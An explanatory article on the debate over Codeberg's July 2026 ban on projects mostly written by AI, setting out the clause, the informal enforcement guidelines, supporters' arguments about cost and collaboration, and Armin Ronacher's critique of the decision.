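# The developer debate over Codeberg's ban on AI-generated projects

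## What Codeberg decided in July 2026

Codeberg is a website where programmers store free software and work on it together. A small non-profit association in Berlin runs it, and in July 2026 its members voted to keep out projects that consist mostly of AI-written code. Developers have argued about the rule ever since. Some welcomed it. Others accepted that the association had the right to decide but thought it had drawn the line in the wrong place, and a few began looking for somewhere else to put their code. Much of the argument is about what exactly the rule forbids and how the people who run the site have promised to apply it.

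### The site and the association

Programmers call a site of this kind a forge. Its core is the repository, which holds a project's source code and the history of every change. A forge also provides tools for collaboration. Users report bugs as "issues", and outsiders propose changes as "patches" or "pull requests", which the project's maintainers accept or refuse. Many forges also offer CI/CD (continuous integration and delivery), in which the host's machines automatically build, test and release the software each time the code changes. This can use a lot of computing power, which the host pays for.

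The best-known forge is GitHub, which Microsoft bought in 2018. Codeberg provides a similar service on a far smaller budget and is owned by a registered association, Codeberg e.V. (*eingetragener Verein*). In a letter to supporters in late 2025, Codeberg counted more than 300,000 repositories and just over 200,000 user accounts. The site ran on three servers, one of them donated, and the association had two part-time employees. Of its 1,208 members, 786 could vote. Nearly all the rest were supporting members without a vote, including all 61 corporate members. People who only have an account on the site cannot vote.

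The members meet in an annual assembly. Every second year they elect a Presidium of up to eight people, which carries out the assembly's decisions and appoints an Executive Board to run the site day to day. Voting members also approve the budget. When Codeberg published its 2026 budget, it had 1,691 paying members and took some pride in having no large sponsor, venture capital fund or big customer that could pressure it.

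Codeberg restricted what it hosted well before it had a rule on AI. Public repositories must carry a free licence, which lets anyone use, study, change and share the work. Software under such a licence is free and open-source software, or FLOSS in Codeberg's texts. Some of these licences are "copyleft", meaning that anyone who passes on a changed version must do so under the same terms. The Terms of Use allow private repositories only for things that free-software projects need, such as passwords or unfinished releases, and for small personal files. GitHub has no free-software mission and hosts plenty of closed commercial code.

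The assembly had already changed what the site accepts in 2025, when members replaced a requirement to use licences approved by two outside bodies with a definition of their own. The new definition allowed work by authors, artists and conference speakers that had technically broken the old rules but that Codeberg had quietly tolerated.

### Why projects had been moving there

The two forges have also taken opposite approaches to AI. Microsoft sells Copilot, a programming assistant built on a large language model (LLM), and has been integrating it into GitHub. An LLM is an AI model that is trained on large amounts of text and code and can write both. Microsoft has also been adding coding agents, which use an LLM to write, run and change code over many steps with little human input.

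Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, decided to leave GitHub mainly because of Copilot. Slashdot's *Gentoo Linux Plans Migration from GitHub* quotes the project's review of 2025, which blamed "continuous attempts to force Copilot usage for our repositories". The move was limited, because Gentoo has always kept its main repositories and bug tracker on its own machines and used GitHub only for copies and pull requests. In February 2026 it began taking contributions through Codeberg as an alternative to GitHub. PC Gamer's *After Microsoft couldn't keep its AI hands to itself* called this the start of a long process and noted that Microsoft had trained its models on public code from GitHub.

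AI was a secondary reason for the programming language Zig's move from GitHub to Codeberg. In the Zig Software Foundation's *Migrating from GitHub to Codeberg* (2025), Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, complained mainly about GitHub's CI/CD service. He wrote that it picked jobs seemingly at random and that the backlog grew so long that even changes to Zig's main branch went unchecked. He did not want to spend donations on extra hardware to work around that. Zig also refuses all LLM-written contributions, and Kelley expected "as a bonus" to see fewer violations of that policy once contributors were away from GitHub's prompts to file an issue with Copilot.

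Some newcomers came for reasons unrelated to Copilot. GNU Guix, another free-software project, decided to move its repositories, issues and patches to Codeberg. In *Migrating repositories, issues, and patches to Codeberg*, Courtès wrote that the project's old arrangements put off new contributors and took too much labour to keep running. So the site had attracted some people who wanted to get away from AI features and others who wanted a working forge with no company behind it.

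### The proposals and the ballot

The blogger マリウス, who objects to both proposals, writes in *I Regret Migrating to Codeberg* that the one against AI-written projects appeared on 29 June 2026 and a separate one against cryptocurrency projects on 2 July. Codeberg's announcement after the vote, *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs*, gives neither date. Both dates are consistent with the 14-day ballot, which closed on 22 July and so must have opened around 8 July.

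The first proposal, number 1253 in Codeberg's public tracker, was to extend the Terms of Use "to prohibit LLM-extrusions", according to the title a user copied into the Privacy Guides forum thread *Codeberg to disallow Cryptocurrency projects*. "Extrusion" is a scornful word for LLM output, implying that it was squeezed out of a machine rather than written.

Members discussed the proposals live at the annual assembly and then voted online. The rule on AI-written projects passed by 358 votes to 144, with 14 abstentions, as OMG! Ubuntu's *Codeberg bans AI generated code* (2026) reported the day after the ballot closed. Of the 516 ballots, 69 per cent were in favour. Around half of the active members voted, which Codeberg considered a high turnout. Bastian Greshake Tzovaras, Otto Richter and William Zijl announced the result on Codeberg's blog on 23 July. Richter and Zijl were also responsible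 for running the site, as the Presidium had appointed both to the Executive Board for 2025–2026.

A companion motion on AI also passed, with much less dispute. Codeberg pledges that neither the forge nor its associated services will use the code or data of projects and users to train LLMs. OMG! Ubuntu remarked that this was never likely to happen. The pledge binds only Codeberg, so it does not restrict AI companies' crawlers, which Codeberg complains about at length. Slashdot's *Codeberg Bans Cryptocurrency and LLM-Generated Code Projects* repeated a report from the site Hackaday that the motion forbids anyone to scrape project code for use in LLMs, but the text Codeberg published contains no such ban.

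Alongside the pledge, Codeberg declared that, as an association, it believes LLMs to be "incompatible with responsibly creating and maintaining free & open source software". This declaration is not grounds for removing a repository, but it is harsher than anything in the rule itself, and it is hard to reconcile with the allowances the same post makes for developers who use LLMs every day.

Codeberg added "cryptocurrency related projects" to the Terms as an example of "content that harms the reputation of Codeberg". The example is part of an existing rule against hateful and violent material, not a separate point. Users in *Codeberg to disallow Cryptocurrency projects* disagreed about what this meant. One argued that it covers only scams and other shady projects, since only those harm a reputation. Another answered that the wording plainly doesn't mean that, whatever the drafters intended.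 The announcement of 23 July does not discuss cryptocurrency.

### The clause, part by part

The new rule on AI is point 2.7 of the Terms of Use, as It's FOSS's *Codeberg Has Drawn a Hard Line on Use of AI* notes. Borisov's *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI* prints it in full. Users may no longer host projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI, and the clause gives Claude and OpenAI's Codex as examples. Its second sentence gives two reasons for the ban.

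The ban applies to projects as a whole. Its wording does not cover a maintainer who accepts one AI-written patch into a large hand-written program, or a developer who asks an LLM for help with a difficult function. Borisov also reads it as allowing limited assistance.

The clause is hard to apply because it gives no figure or unit of measurement for "mostly consist". A program might have 3,000 lines that its author typed and 5,000 lines of automated tests that a coding agent produced. By line count, it consists mostly of AI-written code, but its author might honestly say that it does not, because they consider the tests secondary to the program. Counting commits (saved sets of changes to a project) could give another answer. Borisov points out that Codeberg has not explained how it will decide such cases.

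The words "written by" base the test on where the code came from, and nothing a person does to the code afterwards exempts it. This makes the clause broader than the shorthand both sides use for it. Codeberg's announcement describes a ban on "vibe-coded" projects, and vibe-coding usually means prompting an AI and accepting the output with little or no reading of the code. Someone who reads, questions and corrects every function that Claude produces is not vibe-coding, but on Borisov's reading the project is still forbidden if most of the code came from the model.

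The ban names Claude and Codex only as examples, introducing them with "such as". Claude is Anthropic's family of models, and Anthropic also sells a coding agent called Claude Code. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. Because the list is open, Copilot must also count, and presumably so must a model that a developer runs on their own machine.

The first reason is that such projects have an "unclear copyright status". Here the clause refers to earlier points of the Terms, including the requirement of a free licence. A licence is permission from the copyright holder, so if nobody can tell who holds the copyright in a piece of code, or whether anyone does, nobody can be sure that its licence has any legal effect.

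The second reason is that these projects have "little safeguards to ensure that they do not include harmful code". Borisov paraphrases this as a complaint that AI tools lack adequate protection against producing malicious code, but in the clause, the projects lack the safeguards. The difference matters a little because maintainers can safeguard a project by reading its code, whereas a tool's user cannot control the safeguards built into the tool. The concern is most convincing for code that nobody has read, but the ban also covers code that people have reviewed line by line.

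Neither reason concerns money, disk space or the health of free-software communities. Those subjects take up most of the announcement, and they become prominent again when it discusses practical matters.

### The informal guidelines

Codeberg conceded that it had no easy answer for developers who wanted to know how the ban applied to them. Instead, it offered "some early, but informal guidelines" in three lists. These guidelines appear in a blog post and are not part of the Terms.

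| What Codeberg expects | Cases it lists |
|---|---|
| Unlikely to be affected | Projects with an active community that cares for the software; projects with a significant history from before LLMs; maintainers who accepted AI-written contributions from others, knowingly or not, in projects that otherwise make no heavy use of LLMs |
| Discouraged, but likely to be tolerated | Side projects and experiments that use few resources; specialised tools and scripts that would hardly have found a community anyway |
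| Possibly no longer welcome | Projects that LLM agents create autonomously; projects that people write and maintain with heavy use of LLMs; projects whose storage or CI/CD use is far beyond what the people involved could have created by hand; projects closely tied to LLMs, such as AI-written tools for using them; users who send AI-written contributions to projects that forbid them |

The clause is only about who or what wrote most of the code, but in the lists Codeberg also considers whether the project has a community, how old it is, how much it costs to host and what it is for. A small script written entirely by Claude violates the clause, but Codeberg will probably leave it alone. A program with a long history whose maintainers have recently handed nearly all the work to an agent fits the first list because of its age and the third because of its methods. Codeberg has not explained which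 list would take precedence.

The last entry in the table covers conduct rather than hosting, and it protects other people's projects. For example, a contributor who keeps sending AI-written patches to Zig, against Zig's policy, could get into trouble with Codeberg as well, even if they own no repositories there.

Codeberg likened the middle group to private repositories, which it also discourages but mostly tolerates. The case of artists and authors in 2025 is another precedent. The people who run the site seem comfortable with strict terms and lenient enforcement. That suits developers who trust them, but the clause is binding and the lists are not, so a moderator who removed a harmless AI-written script would be acting within the Terms.

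For the time being, moderators would work out the rule in practice from cases like those in the lists. Codeberg said it would not carry out a mass deletion within days, start by compiling a complete list of repositories to remove, or spend significant time or resources scanning the site automatically. Developers in the third group did not have to leave at once, though Codeberg suggested that other places might suit them better. The association said the change "sends a strong signal" about its mission. One user in *Codeberg to disallow Cryptocurrency projects* had similarly thought the rule was more about sending a message than policing every vibe-coded project on the site.

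The July wording appears to be unchanged. As of 24 October 2026, Codeberg had posted nothing on its blog since the 23 July announcement, so it had published no amendment to the clause or firmer guidelines there. The assembly meets once a year, so a change by the same route would ordinarily have to wait until 2027.

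## The case for the ban

In most of the 23 July announcement, Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl argue that LLMs are harming free software as a whole. They explain how the rule will work only in the last part. Greshake Tzovaras also posted a slightly shortened version on another blog, because the core of the argument seemed to apply well beyond Codeberg. Other supporters adopted parts of the argument and added their own reasons, some of which would justify a much wider ban than the one that passed.

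### Who pays for LLMs

LLMs are expensive to build and run, and Codeberg begins by claiming that AI companies shift much of the burden onto everyone else. It lists higher hardware prices, energy use and environmental damage, which also affect people who don't use LLMs. It writes that data centres in Frankfurt already use 40 per cent of the local electricity, and that the companies behind them want to burn fossil fuels to get more.

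Codeberg bears some of these burdens directly. Anyone can copy a whole repository, including its history, with a single command, and Codeberg is happy for people to do so. The crawlers that collect training data for AI companies instead try to read every page of the site. They request every possible filtered view of a list of issues, and every file as it stood at every point in a project's history, even if the file never changed. These requests trigger resource-intensive database queries. Administrators then have to build defences, which also limit or block some legitimate users.

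Hardware is the other direct cost. Codeberg owns its servers, so rising cloud rents do not affect it, but a type of drive it bought for €700 some years ago now costs €3,700 and is often out of stock. Only the largest cloud companies have reliable supply agreements, so Codeberg expects small operators to fall further behind.

None of this is a reason to remove any particular project, because crawlers also read hand-written projects and drives would cost the same if Codeberg deleted every AI-written repository. But higher prices make storage and computing time scarcer, which supports Codeberg's next claim that an association funded by donations should save them for projects that people share.

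### The development team of none

Codeberg's main complaint about the projects themselves is that many of their developers use resources as if they had a community, and don't seem to realise that they have none. Under the heading "The development team of none", it writes that a developer with an LLM can work at the pace of a large team, but is often alone with "a statistical machine that turns energy into code". These developers run heavy CI/CD tests, often publish large ready-to-run versions of their programs, and sometimes seem to support more platforms than they have users. According to Codeberg, some projects with one developer and virtually no users, which it calls "ghost projects", consume as many resources as its largest community projects, or more.

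The complaint makes most sense as a point about how typing code by hand used to keep projects small. A project that kept a host's machines busy usually had several people behind it, but a coding agent removes that limit. Suppose an agent makes fifty changes in an evening and each change triggers builds for five operating systems. One person has then triggered 250 builds, perhaps for a program that nobody else will ever install. On Lemmy, a network of linked discussion forums, a supporter of the ban called urushitan thought this made capacity impossible to plan, because a host can estimate how fast hand-written code will grow but not how fast AI-written code will.

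Codeberg does not say how many ghost projects it hosts or what share of its resources they use. Critics reply that much important free software has a single maintainer. Codeberg is not complaining about lone maintainers with small repositories and many users, but the clause does not mention users or resources.

### How one-off code could weaken collaboration

The rest of Codeberg's argument does not depend on storage costs. Codeberg describes free software as a social phenomenon that depends on free sharing and mutual learning. Very small tools are part of this, because people reuse them and can start collaborating around them.

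A few years ago, a photographer who wanted a program to sort pictures by date might have found an existing tool, noticed that it mishandled the files from one camera, and reported the bug or sent a fix. Now they can get a new program from an LLM in less time than finding the old one would take. They have what they need, but the existing tool has lost a user, a bug report and possibly a future maintainer. If they upload the new program, there is more public code, but in Codeberg's view nobody really wrote it and nobody is maintaining it.

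Codeberg also thinks that LLMs are eroding trust between the people who still collaborate. Maintainers receive contributions, often from well-meaning people, that take little effort to generate but a long time to review. Users can no longer easily tell a project run by experienced developers from one that an LLM produced without meaningful oversight. Some people who carefully analyse a bug by hand are accused of using an LLM, while others tell their LLMs to hide the signs, so everyone reads each other's work with more suspicion. Codeberg also objects to what it calls "license laundering", in which an LLM reproduces copyleft code from its training data without the obligation to share changes.

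It then argues that these effects form a "vicious cycle". As working with others becomes more tiring and less rewarding, fewer people contribute to existing projects and more generate something for their own use. That leaves more unmaintained code and fewer good collaborators, which makes working with others even less rewarding.

The argument is coherent. Everyone in the cycle acts sensibly from their own point of view, which is a reason for a shared institution to step in rather than leave the matter to individuals. But the argument depends on how many people who generate one-off programs would otherwise have joined an existing project. A photographer who would have kept sorting pictures by hand, for example, has taken nothing away from anyone. Codeberg gives its own impressions of how many would have joined, not measurements.

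It is also unclear how much a host can do about the cycle. The ban removes one place to publish the photographer's program, but the photographer still has the program and still does not need the old tool. The ban could do more for trust, since visitors to a site that excludes projects that are mostly AI-generated can start by assuming that a person wrote what they are reading. But some people already hide their use of LLMs, and the ban gives them another reason to do so.

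Codeberg concludes that sharing the output of a prompt and calling it free software "does not make the world a better place". It says it will not use its limited resources to store "single-use software that would pollute our FLOSS commons". Yet it expects to tolerate small AI-written scripts, which are clear examples of single-use software. Codeberg therefore seems to object to such code in principle but to act mainly when hosting it takes a lot of resources.

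### Other practical reasons

Cost also persuaded Sourav Rudra of It's FOSS, who thought Codeberg "did the right thing" because a host that is just becoming popular cannot risk overspending. Rudra saw no contradiction in Linux accepting AI-written patches, since Linux has so many reviewers that somebody usually catches a bad one quickly. OMG! Ubuntu compared Codeberg with Flathub, a site that distributes Linux applications. Flathub had recently changed its policy on AI-assisted code, mainly to spare volunteer reviewers from large numbers of throwaway submissions, whereas Codeberg was worried about the cost of hosting them.

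On Lemmy, spartanatreyu argued that vibe-coders would lose little by leaving Codeberg. Some produce a hundred throwaway projects and abandon each within weeks. Those projects don't need a forge, because nobody will file issues or send patches, and a later model could produce a better version anyway. Cloud storage would be enough, at a price spartanatreyu put at about $1.20 a year for archiving 100 gigabytes. Other vibe-coders concentrate on one project. spartanatreyu claimed that its code changes too fast to be worth reading, that bug reports referring to the code soon go out of date, and that its builds need more powerful machines than a community host can offer. In spartanatreyu's view, these people would be better off running their own forge.

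This argument is convincing for the throwaway projects, but much less so for the others, which spartanatreyu admits "may actually get used by people". Users want somewhere to download a program and report bugs even if they never look at the code, and by Codeberg's own argument, a project with users is worth hosting.

Some supporters cared more about security, which is one of the two reasons given in the clause. In the same thread, moonpiedumplings had no objection to a vibe-coded script that sorts files, but did not want to host a vibe-coded network application whose author was urging people to install it, because it "could explode later". Urushitan asked whether Codeberg should then remove badly secured handwritten programs too. Moonpiedumplings replied that a person who wrote a bad program can usually understand the problem and fix it, but that somebody who never understood the design probably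 can't keep it fixed. This is a good reason to worry about code whose author doesn't understand it, but not about AI-written code that a competent developer has checked.

ZILtoid1991, another user there, feared that generated projects would draw attention away from human-made ones. Zos_Kia asked why the human-made competitor wouldn't win on its merits if generated code is garbage. Vanillama answered that hardly anyone inspects the code of a program that appears to work, and that people can publish generated programs far faster than anyone can review them.

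Many supporters doubted that Codeberg could enforce the rule consistently but wanted it anyway. Moonpiedumplings valued having "a rule to point to" when moderators remove something, and thingsiplay thought it would spare moderators from repeating the same argument with every developer. In *Codeberg new LLM policy*, a discussion on a forum for Zig programmers, one participant expected the rule to keep out most AI-generated projects without any enforcement. Another thought it would change little, since people who choose Codeberg tend to avoid AI already. A third was happy with that, because the rule could help keep things as they were.

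### Holwerda's article and its readers

The best-known statement of support appeared on the technology news site OSnews a day before Codeberg published its own. In *Codeberg’s programmer user base overwhelmingly votes to ban slopcoded projects*, Thom Holwerda (2026) presented the result as a vote for a "complete ban" on "slopcoded" projects, a scornful term for vibe-coded ones. He does not mention drives, crawlers or CI/CD.

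Holwerda considers programming "a form of artistic expression", no different from writing, painting or composing. Holwerda argues that writers, painters and composers oppose AI, so it is natural for programmers to feel the same, and that only somebody caught up in AI hysteria would find the vote surprising. Holwerda also cites polls in which 70 to 80 per cent of people oppose AI.

The article ends with Holwerda's reply to readers who like AI and had called the site's stance extremist. Holwerda says that a writer with no boss, promotion or layoff to worry about can speak freely, and recommends an essay by Nikhil Suresh on how enthusiasm for AI is damaging decisions inside companies. Many programmers work for employers who want them to use AI, so it is worth hearing from a writer who doesn't. But Holwerda's independence is only evidence of sincerity, and doesn't show that programmers who praise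 the tools are wrong or do so under pressure.

The argument from art appeals to people who love programming. One Slashdot user argued that if coding is defined as a human art form, the evil of generated code becomes obvious. Another user, playing devil's advocate, replied that much programming is just writing instructions for a machine. Programmers once looked up numerical codes in a handbook, then handed that work to compilers, which translate a more readable language into the codes, and few people regret it. Whether programming is an art probably depends on the program and the person writing it. The argument from art also doesn't distinguish between a project that is 60 per cent AI-written and one that is 20 per cent.

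Alfman, a reader commenting on the OSnews article, quoted the clause and pointed out that it "doesn't actually ban AI coding assistants". The clause covers only projects that consist mostly of generated code, so people could vote for it without opposing AI in general. Alfman was happy to see Codeberg exclude projects "generated without much thought and without an author who understands the code", and equally happy that developers could keep using AI to solve problems.

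Alfman is right that the vote was not against AI assistance, and it does not prove how programmers feel about AI in general. But Alfman makes the clause sound milder than it is, since developers who understand their code are still subject to it. Holwerda's "complete ban" is accurate if it refers only to mostly generated projects, because the text has no exceptions and Codeberg did not publish its lenient guidelines until the following day.

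Another reader, Geck, thought copyright was the obvious reason for the ban, because AI companies trained their models on everything regardless of licence, which makes the output a liability to anyone who hosts or shares it. Jchildrose, a long-time reader, was disappointed in the site and compared Holwerda to the mainframe operators and network administrators who had refused each new technology and "all got left behind". They argued that prompting can be creative if the person understands what both they and the LLM are doing, and wanted critics to demand transparency, attribution and accountability from AI instead of wishing it would disappear. The last commenter found Codeberg's stance reasonable and suggested that people who love AI use GitHub, so that everyone would be happy.

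Alfman defends AI assistants at length and considers total opposition to AI extremist, but does not object to the rule.

### The right to choose what to host

Many supporters made a fuller version of that last commenter's suggestion. They argued that Codeberg is a club funded by donations and may decide what to do with its own machines. People can use Codeberg without paying or joining the association, and moonpiedumplings saw no obligation to host a stranger's project for free.

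Codeberg never promised to host everything. It has always turned away closed software and allowed private repositories only for limited purposes. Supporters of the ban argue that anyone who accepted those restrictions can hardly object to restrictions as such. This is a fair answer to people who thought of Codeberg as a neutral public utility, but the precedent is not exact. The requirement for a free licence concerns what other people may do with the code, while the new rule concerns how someone made it. A generated program under a free licence may be just as easy to run, study and change as one written by a person.

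The argument also depends on people being able to host their projects elsewhere. Codeberg runs on Forgejo, a free program that anyone can install. One Slashdot user reported that it runs on a rented server costing €3, with at least another €3 for CI/CD, and even on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. Another told critics to copy Codeberg's model by starting a host at home, asking for donations and expanding as money comes in. A participant in *Codeberg new LLM policy* added that anyone who can pay for an LLM can pay for a server, and could otherwise use GitHub.

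Few critics dispute Codeberg's right to make the rule. Ronacher (2026), in *Codeberg Divides*, calls the association "entirely within its rights" and objects to how it used them. Codeberg's right comes from freedom of association, which would protect a foolish rule just as well. An anonymous Slashdot user made that point by joking that small hosts might one day decide they no longer like projects with an "e" in their name. The freedom to leave also helps a project less once it has moved its issues, links and contributors to the site, because these are harder to transfer than the code.

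### Which reasons fit the clause

Supporters voted for the ban for different reasons. Some wanted to protect Codeberg's small budget, others a way of working together, and others wanted as little to do with generative AI as possible.

As a way to protect Codeberg's budget, the clause is a rough substitute for a rule about resources. It excludes tiny AI-written scripts that cost almost nothing to host and allows hand-written projects with enormous builds. The informal guidelines, which take storage and CI/CD into account, suit this purpose much better. FizzyOrange, in the thread with spartanatreyu, thought the rule reasonable but would have preferred Codeberg to charge what hosting costs. The user who started the thread replied that the cost of storing repositories probably wasn't the issue, and that legal problems and noise drowning out real projects mattered more.

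The clause comes closer to serving people who care about collaboration. In a discussion that Kissaki started on Lemmy, litchralee praised Codeberg for fostering human communities, and many vibe-coded projects have no community. But the clause still allows abandoned hand-written projects, many of which have no community either, and it does nothing about the low-effort patches that exhaust maintainers. A rule designed to support collaboration would depend on whether a person understands and maintains the code.

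People who oppose generative AI as such have reason to want a much broader ban. Codeberg's complaint about energy and hardware also supports one, since an LLM uses electricity whether it writes a tenth of a project or all of it. One participant in *Codeberg new LLM policy* thought that "only a total rejection of these tools" could protect human collaboration. The forge SourceHut (2026) went nearly that far a month after Codeberg's vote when it banned even AI-assisted code, mainly for reasons of "politics and ethics". The declaration against LLMs that Codeberg's members passed alongside the clause also leans toward a broader rejection.

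All these people could vote together because the clause said "mostly". A member of the association who took part in the Zig discussion welcomed the clause both as a stand against building everything around AI and because responsible use of LLMs "is not forbidden", which suggests the member did not want total rejection. Litchralee thought the agreement might not be final, and read Codeberg's long post as a warning that members could propose further measures if LLMs kept causing trouble.

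## Armin Ronacher's objection: a democratic but suboptimal line

Armin Ronacher published *Codeberg Divides* on 24 July 2026, the day after Codeberg explained the new rule on its blog. He wants GitHub to have serious competitors, preferably including some run by associations, and as a European he cares about Codeberg in particular, but he thought its members had drawn the line in the wrong place. The phrase "a democratic, but suboptimal line" comes from the short description in his list of posts, not from the essay itself.

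### A critic who builds with coding agents

Ronacher created Flask, a popular framework for building websites in Python. According to AI Engineer's conference biography, *Armin Ronacher*, he spent a decade at the software company Sentry and co-founded the company Earendil in 2025. In April 2026, Earendil acquired Pi, an open-source coding agent by Mario Zechner. Ronacher had written that January in *Pi* (2026) that he used the agent "almost exclusively".

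Ronacher therefore has a business interest in free-software projects welcoming coding agents. The ban could also exclude software like his own. Codeberg's list of projects that may no longer be welcome includes AI-written tools for using LLMs, and in May Ronacher published an essay titled *Building Pi With Pi*. The ban doesn't affect Pi, whose issue tracker is on GitHub.

He is also fairly worried about AI. In *Mario and Earendil* (2026), he wrote that these systems can do "a great deal of damage", some of it through slop and noise. According to AI Engineer, he wants people to decide matters such as permissions, dependencies and database changes, because agents increase the amount of code but not the number of people responsible for it. A developer could follow all of this advice and still break Codeberg's rule by letting an agent write most of the code.

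### The steps of the argument

Ronacher accepts that Codeberg had the right to decide and did so democratically, but he says a vote does not show that a decision is good, "particularly for the people already depending on the platform". He needs a host to be predictable and "reasonably neutral towards the Open Source software hosted on it", but it doesn't have to be democratic. GitHub never has been, and he dislikes plenty about it. He thinks a democratic host "without a clear constitution" can be less predictable and less neutral than a company. In an earlier version that circulated the same day, he also asked for dependable infrastructure and wrote that democracy does not guarantee an "inclusive, wise, or even good" decision.

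Ronacher also finds the word "mostly" in the ban vague, since he could not say what percentage of his recent projects he wrote himself, and he expects it to be hard to enforce. That leaves the details to moderators and to the site's community, which he thinks already draws a much harder line than the text does. He bases this on the tone of the discussion and links to a thread on Lobsters, a discussion site for programmers, but quotes none of it. He predicts that "the center will leave", meaning moderate users of AI.

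Ronacher doesn't explain what the missing constitution should contain. Codeberg has bylaws and Terms of Use, so he presumably means commitments that an ordinary majority cannot undo, such as a promise that existing projects may stay under the rules they accepted when they joined. Requiring a larger majority would be another way to limit what an ordinary majority can change. Excluding abstentions, 71 per cent of voters supported the clause, which would have been enough under a two-thirds rule but not under a three-quarters rule.

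The comparison with a company is the weakest step in the argument, because Ronacher himself describes GitHub as unpredictable. In April he complained about its instability, constant product changes and unclear leadership. But the risks differ, because an outage at GitHub can stop a team from working for a day, while a new admission rule can force it to find another host. Someone who moved an AI-built project to Codeberg in May 2026 had about two months before the members voted to ban such projects. Ronacher claims only that a democratic host *can* be worse, which seems right.

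### What Ronacher wants from a host

The April complaints come from *Before GitHub* (2026), in which Ronacher looked back on the places where he had kept his code. He had used SourceForge, his own servers and Bitbucket before moving everything to GitHub. Some of his earliest packages have disappeared because the Python package index only links to his old server, which no longer hosts the files. GitHub prevented much of this kind of loss. Ronacher called the site a library, since people could still find even abandoned projects there, along with their issues and discussions.

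This explains much of his attachment to neutrality. A library is more useful if it keeps things nobody is currently reading. Codeberg, by contrast, wants people to improve software together, and does not want to host generated software "that no one else will ever look at". Even without LLMs, the two would have disagreed about whether a forge should keep a program with one author and no users.

Ronacher called for a "public, boring, well-funded archive" that would preserve source code and releases whatever happened to a particular company, so that no forge had to remain the library forever. He also wanted it to be easier to move projects and copy the discussions around them. A strict forge would then do much less harm, since a project that had to leave could take its history along. For now, a project that leaves may lose years of bug reports and design discussions, which makes a popular forge's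 admission rules more important.

Ronacher had doubts about Codeberg before the ban. In April he wrote that he "definitely cringed" when Zig moved there, and that leaving GitHub had long seemed a symbolic gesture by smaller projects or people with strong views about software freedom. He was starting to take such moves more seriously. The developer Mitchell Hashimoto had just announced that his terminal program, Ghostty, would leave GitHub, and two other projects, Strudel and Tenacity, had gone to Codeberg. In the Hacker News discussion of *Before GitHub*, the user boramalper objected to the remark about Zig and cited Codeberg's non-profit structure and vision as points in its favour. Three months later the members used that structure to pass the ban, which suggests that non-profit ownership protects users from a company's interests but still leaves them subject to other people's convictions.

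*The forge we deserve* (Bojlén, 2026) takes up Ronacher's wish that one company's change of direction should not become a crisis for everyone, and recommends Tangled, a forge that does not depend on a trusted owner. Tangled uses the AT Protocol, an open standard that lets users keep their repositories, issues and comments on their own servers while a central site gathers them. If the people running the central site change course, others can run a compatible copy and read the same data. A vote like Codeberg's could then remove a project from one site without removing it from the network. Bojlén was writing in May with GitHub in mind, but the proposal addresses the July problem just as well.

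### Whether Codeberg was ever neutral

Codeberg had always turned some projects away, so it is unclear why anyone expected it to be neutral. Lalit Maganti (2026), in *GitHub has alternatives, but no replacement*, was not surprised by the ban, because Codeberg had always presented itself as a mission-driven alternative to GitHub and "not neutral infrastructure". Maganti notes that the association's purpose, under its bylaws, includes raising awareness of the "social and philosophical questions" around free software. An organisation with that purpose was likely to take a position on LLMs eventually.

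Ronacher asks only for neutrality towards *open-source* software. Codeberg's older licence rule is a poor precedent for the ban, because a host can refuse closed software and still treat every open-source project alike.

The cryptocurrency rule is a better example, since it also singles out some open-source projects, but Codeberg's members adopted it in the same round of voting. SourceHut, a smaller forge with strong values, is an older example. Maganti notes that its terms prohibit cryptocurrency and blockchain projects. One participant in the Hacker News thread recalled that when GitHub removes a project after a copyright complaint, it also removes all forks, the copies other users have made to work on. After Nintendo acted against popular emulators of its Switch console in 2024, people had to work out who still had the latest version. That is a serious failing in a library, but GitHub's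 removals follow legal claims against particular projects, while Codeberg's rule excludes projects because of how they were made.

On balance, Codeberg became less neutral in July, but it broke no promise. Maganti thinks people were disappointed because they had wanted Codeberg to be "a universal alternative" to GitHub and there was no other obvious candidate. Many services can store a repository, but very few have many users who already have accounts, know how to report a bug and find new projects through people they follow. Maganti has run a private forge for years and still wouldn't use it for a project that needed contributions from strangers, because they would have to create an account even to report a small bug.

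This makes Ronacher's expectation easier to understand. A club can choose its members freely when there are many clubs, but people expect more openness when there is only one. Codeberg is not the only code host, and it never asked for that role. Maganti wonders whether a "deliberately boring company" could fill it by charging developers directly for a pleasant and reliable service. Ronacher asks for something similar when he puts predictability ahead of democracy, although he would like some of the competition to come from associations.

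### Whether vagueness matters when moderators are lenient

*Codeberg Divides* does not discuss the informal guidelines, which address part of its complaint. A program like Flask would probably be safe because of its long history, even if its maintainers now used agents every day, and nobody would have to calculate a percentage.

The guidelines help much less with new projects that are meant to grow. Suppose a developer builds a music player almost entirely with an agent. Codeberg expects to tolerate it while it is a small experiment. Then the developer sets up automatic builds for three operating systems, and the project may now use more resources than one person coding by hand could have justified. If a few hundred people start using the player and some of them help maintain it, it has an active community and is probably safe again. The project broke the clause at every stage, because an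 agent wrote most of the code. The developer would be most at risk just after investing in the project and before finding users.

Codeberg already has other vague limits. Its terms allow small personal files in private repositories, for example, without specifying how small. But if a moderator complains about the size, the owner can delete a few files, whereas a developer told that a project is mostly AI-written would have to rewrite much of it by hand or leave. Lenient enforcement therefore favours people who don't worry much about rules, since those who take the Terms literally may go elsewhere while others upload what they like and wait to see whether anyone objects. It is also unclear whether a moderator could establish the share of AI-written code, and Ronacher's only evidence on this is that he can't do so for his own work.

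He is less convincing about who will set the rule in practice. He mentions moderators and the community together, but so far they have disagreed about how strict it should be. Holwerda, who was commenting from another site and cannot delete repositories, celebrated a "complete ban", whereas the people who run Codeberg published a list of things they expected to overlook.

They can make its owner miserable, however, and Ronacher's earlier writing supports this argument better than *Codeberg Divides* does. In *Communities of Not* (2026), he described how groups built around refusing something can turn to policing other people. When a respected developer tries an LLM, people who had imagined that developer as one of their own feel betrayed and pile on. He wrote the essay in response to an online mob against rsync, a widely used program for copying files. Ronacher accepted that resistance to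 LLMs can be legitimate and admitted that he had behaved in similar ways himself. If that sort of hostility became common on Codeberg, moderate users of AI might leave without ever hearing from a moderator. Ronacher gives no examples of this happening there.

### Who belongs to the center

Ronacher explained what he means by "the center" in *The Center Has a Bias*, published on 11 April 2026. The term covers people between those who reject coding agents outright and those who adopt them with something like religious enthusiasm, but not people who are indifferent to AI. He places himself in this group, as "cautiously excited, but also not without criticism". He argues that a measured opinion takes weeks of real use, long enough to get past both the first disappointment and the early enthusiasm. As a result, people in the center behave much like adopters even when their judgement is mixed,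 and those who reject AI tend to confuse the two groups.

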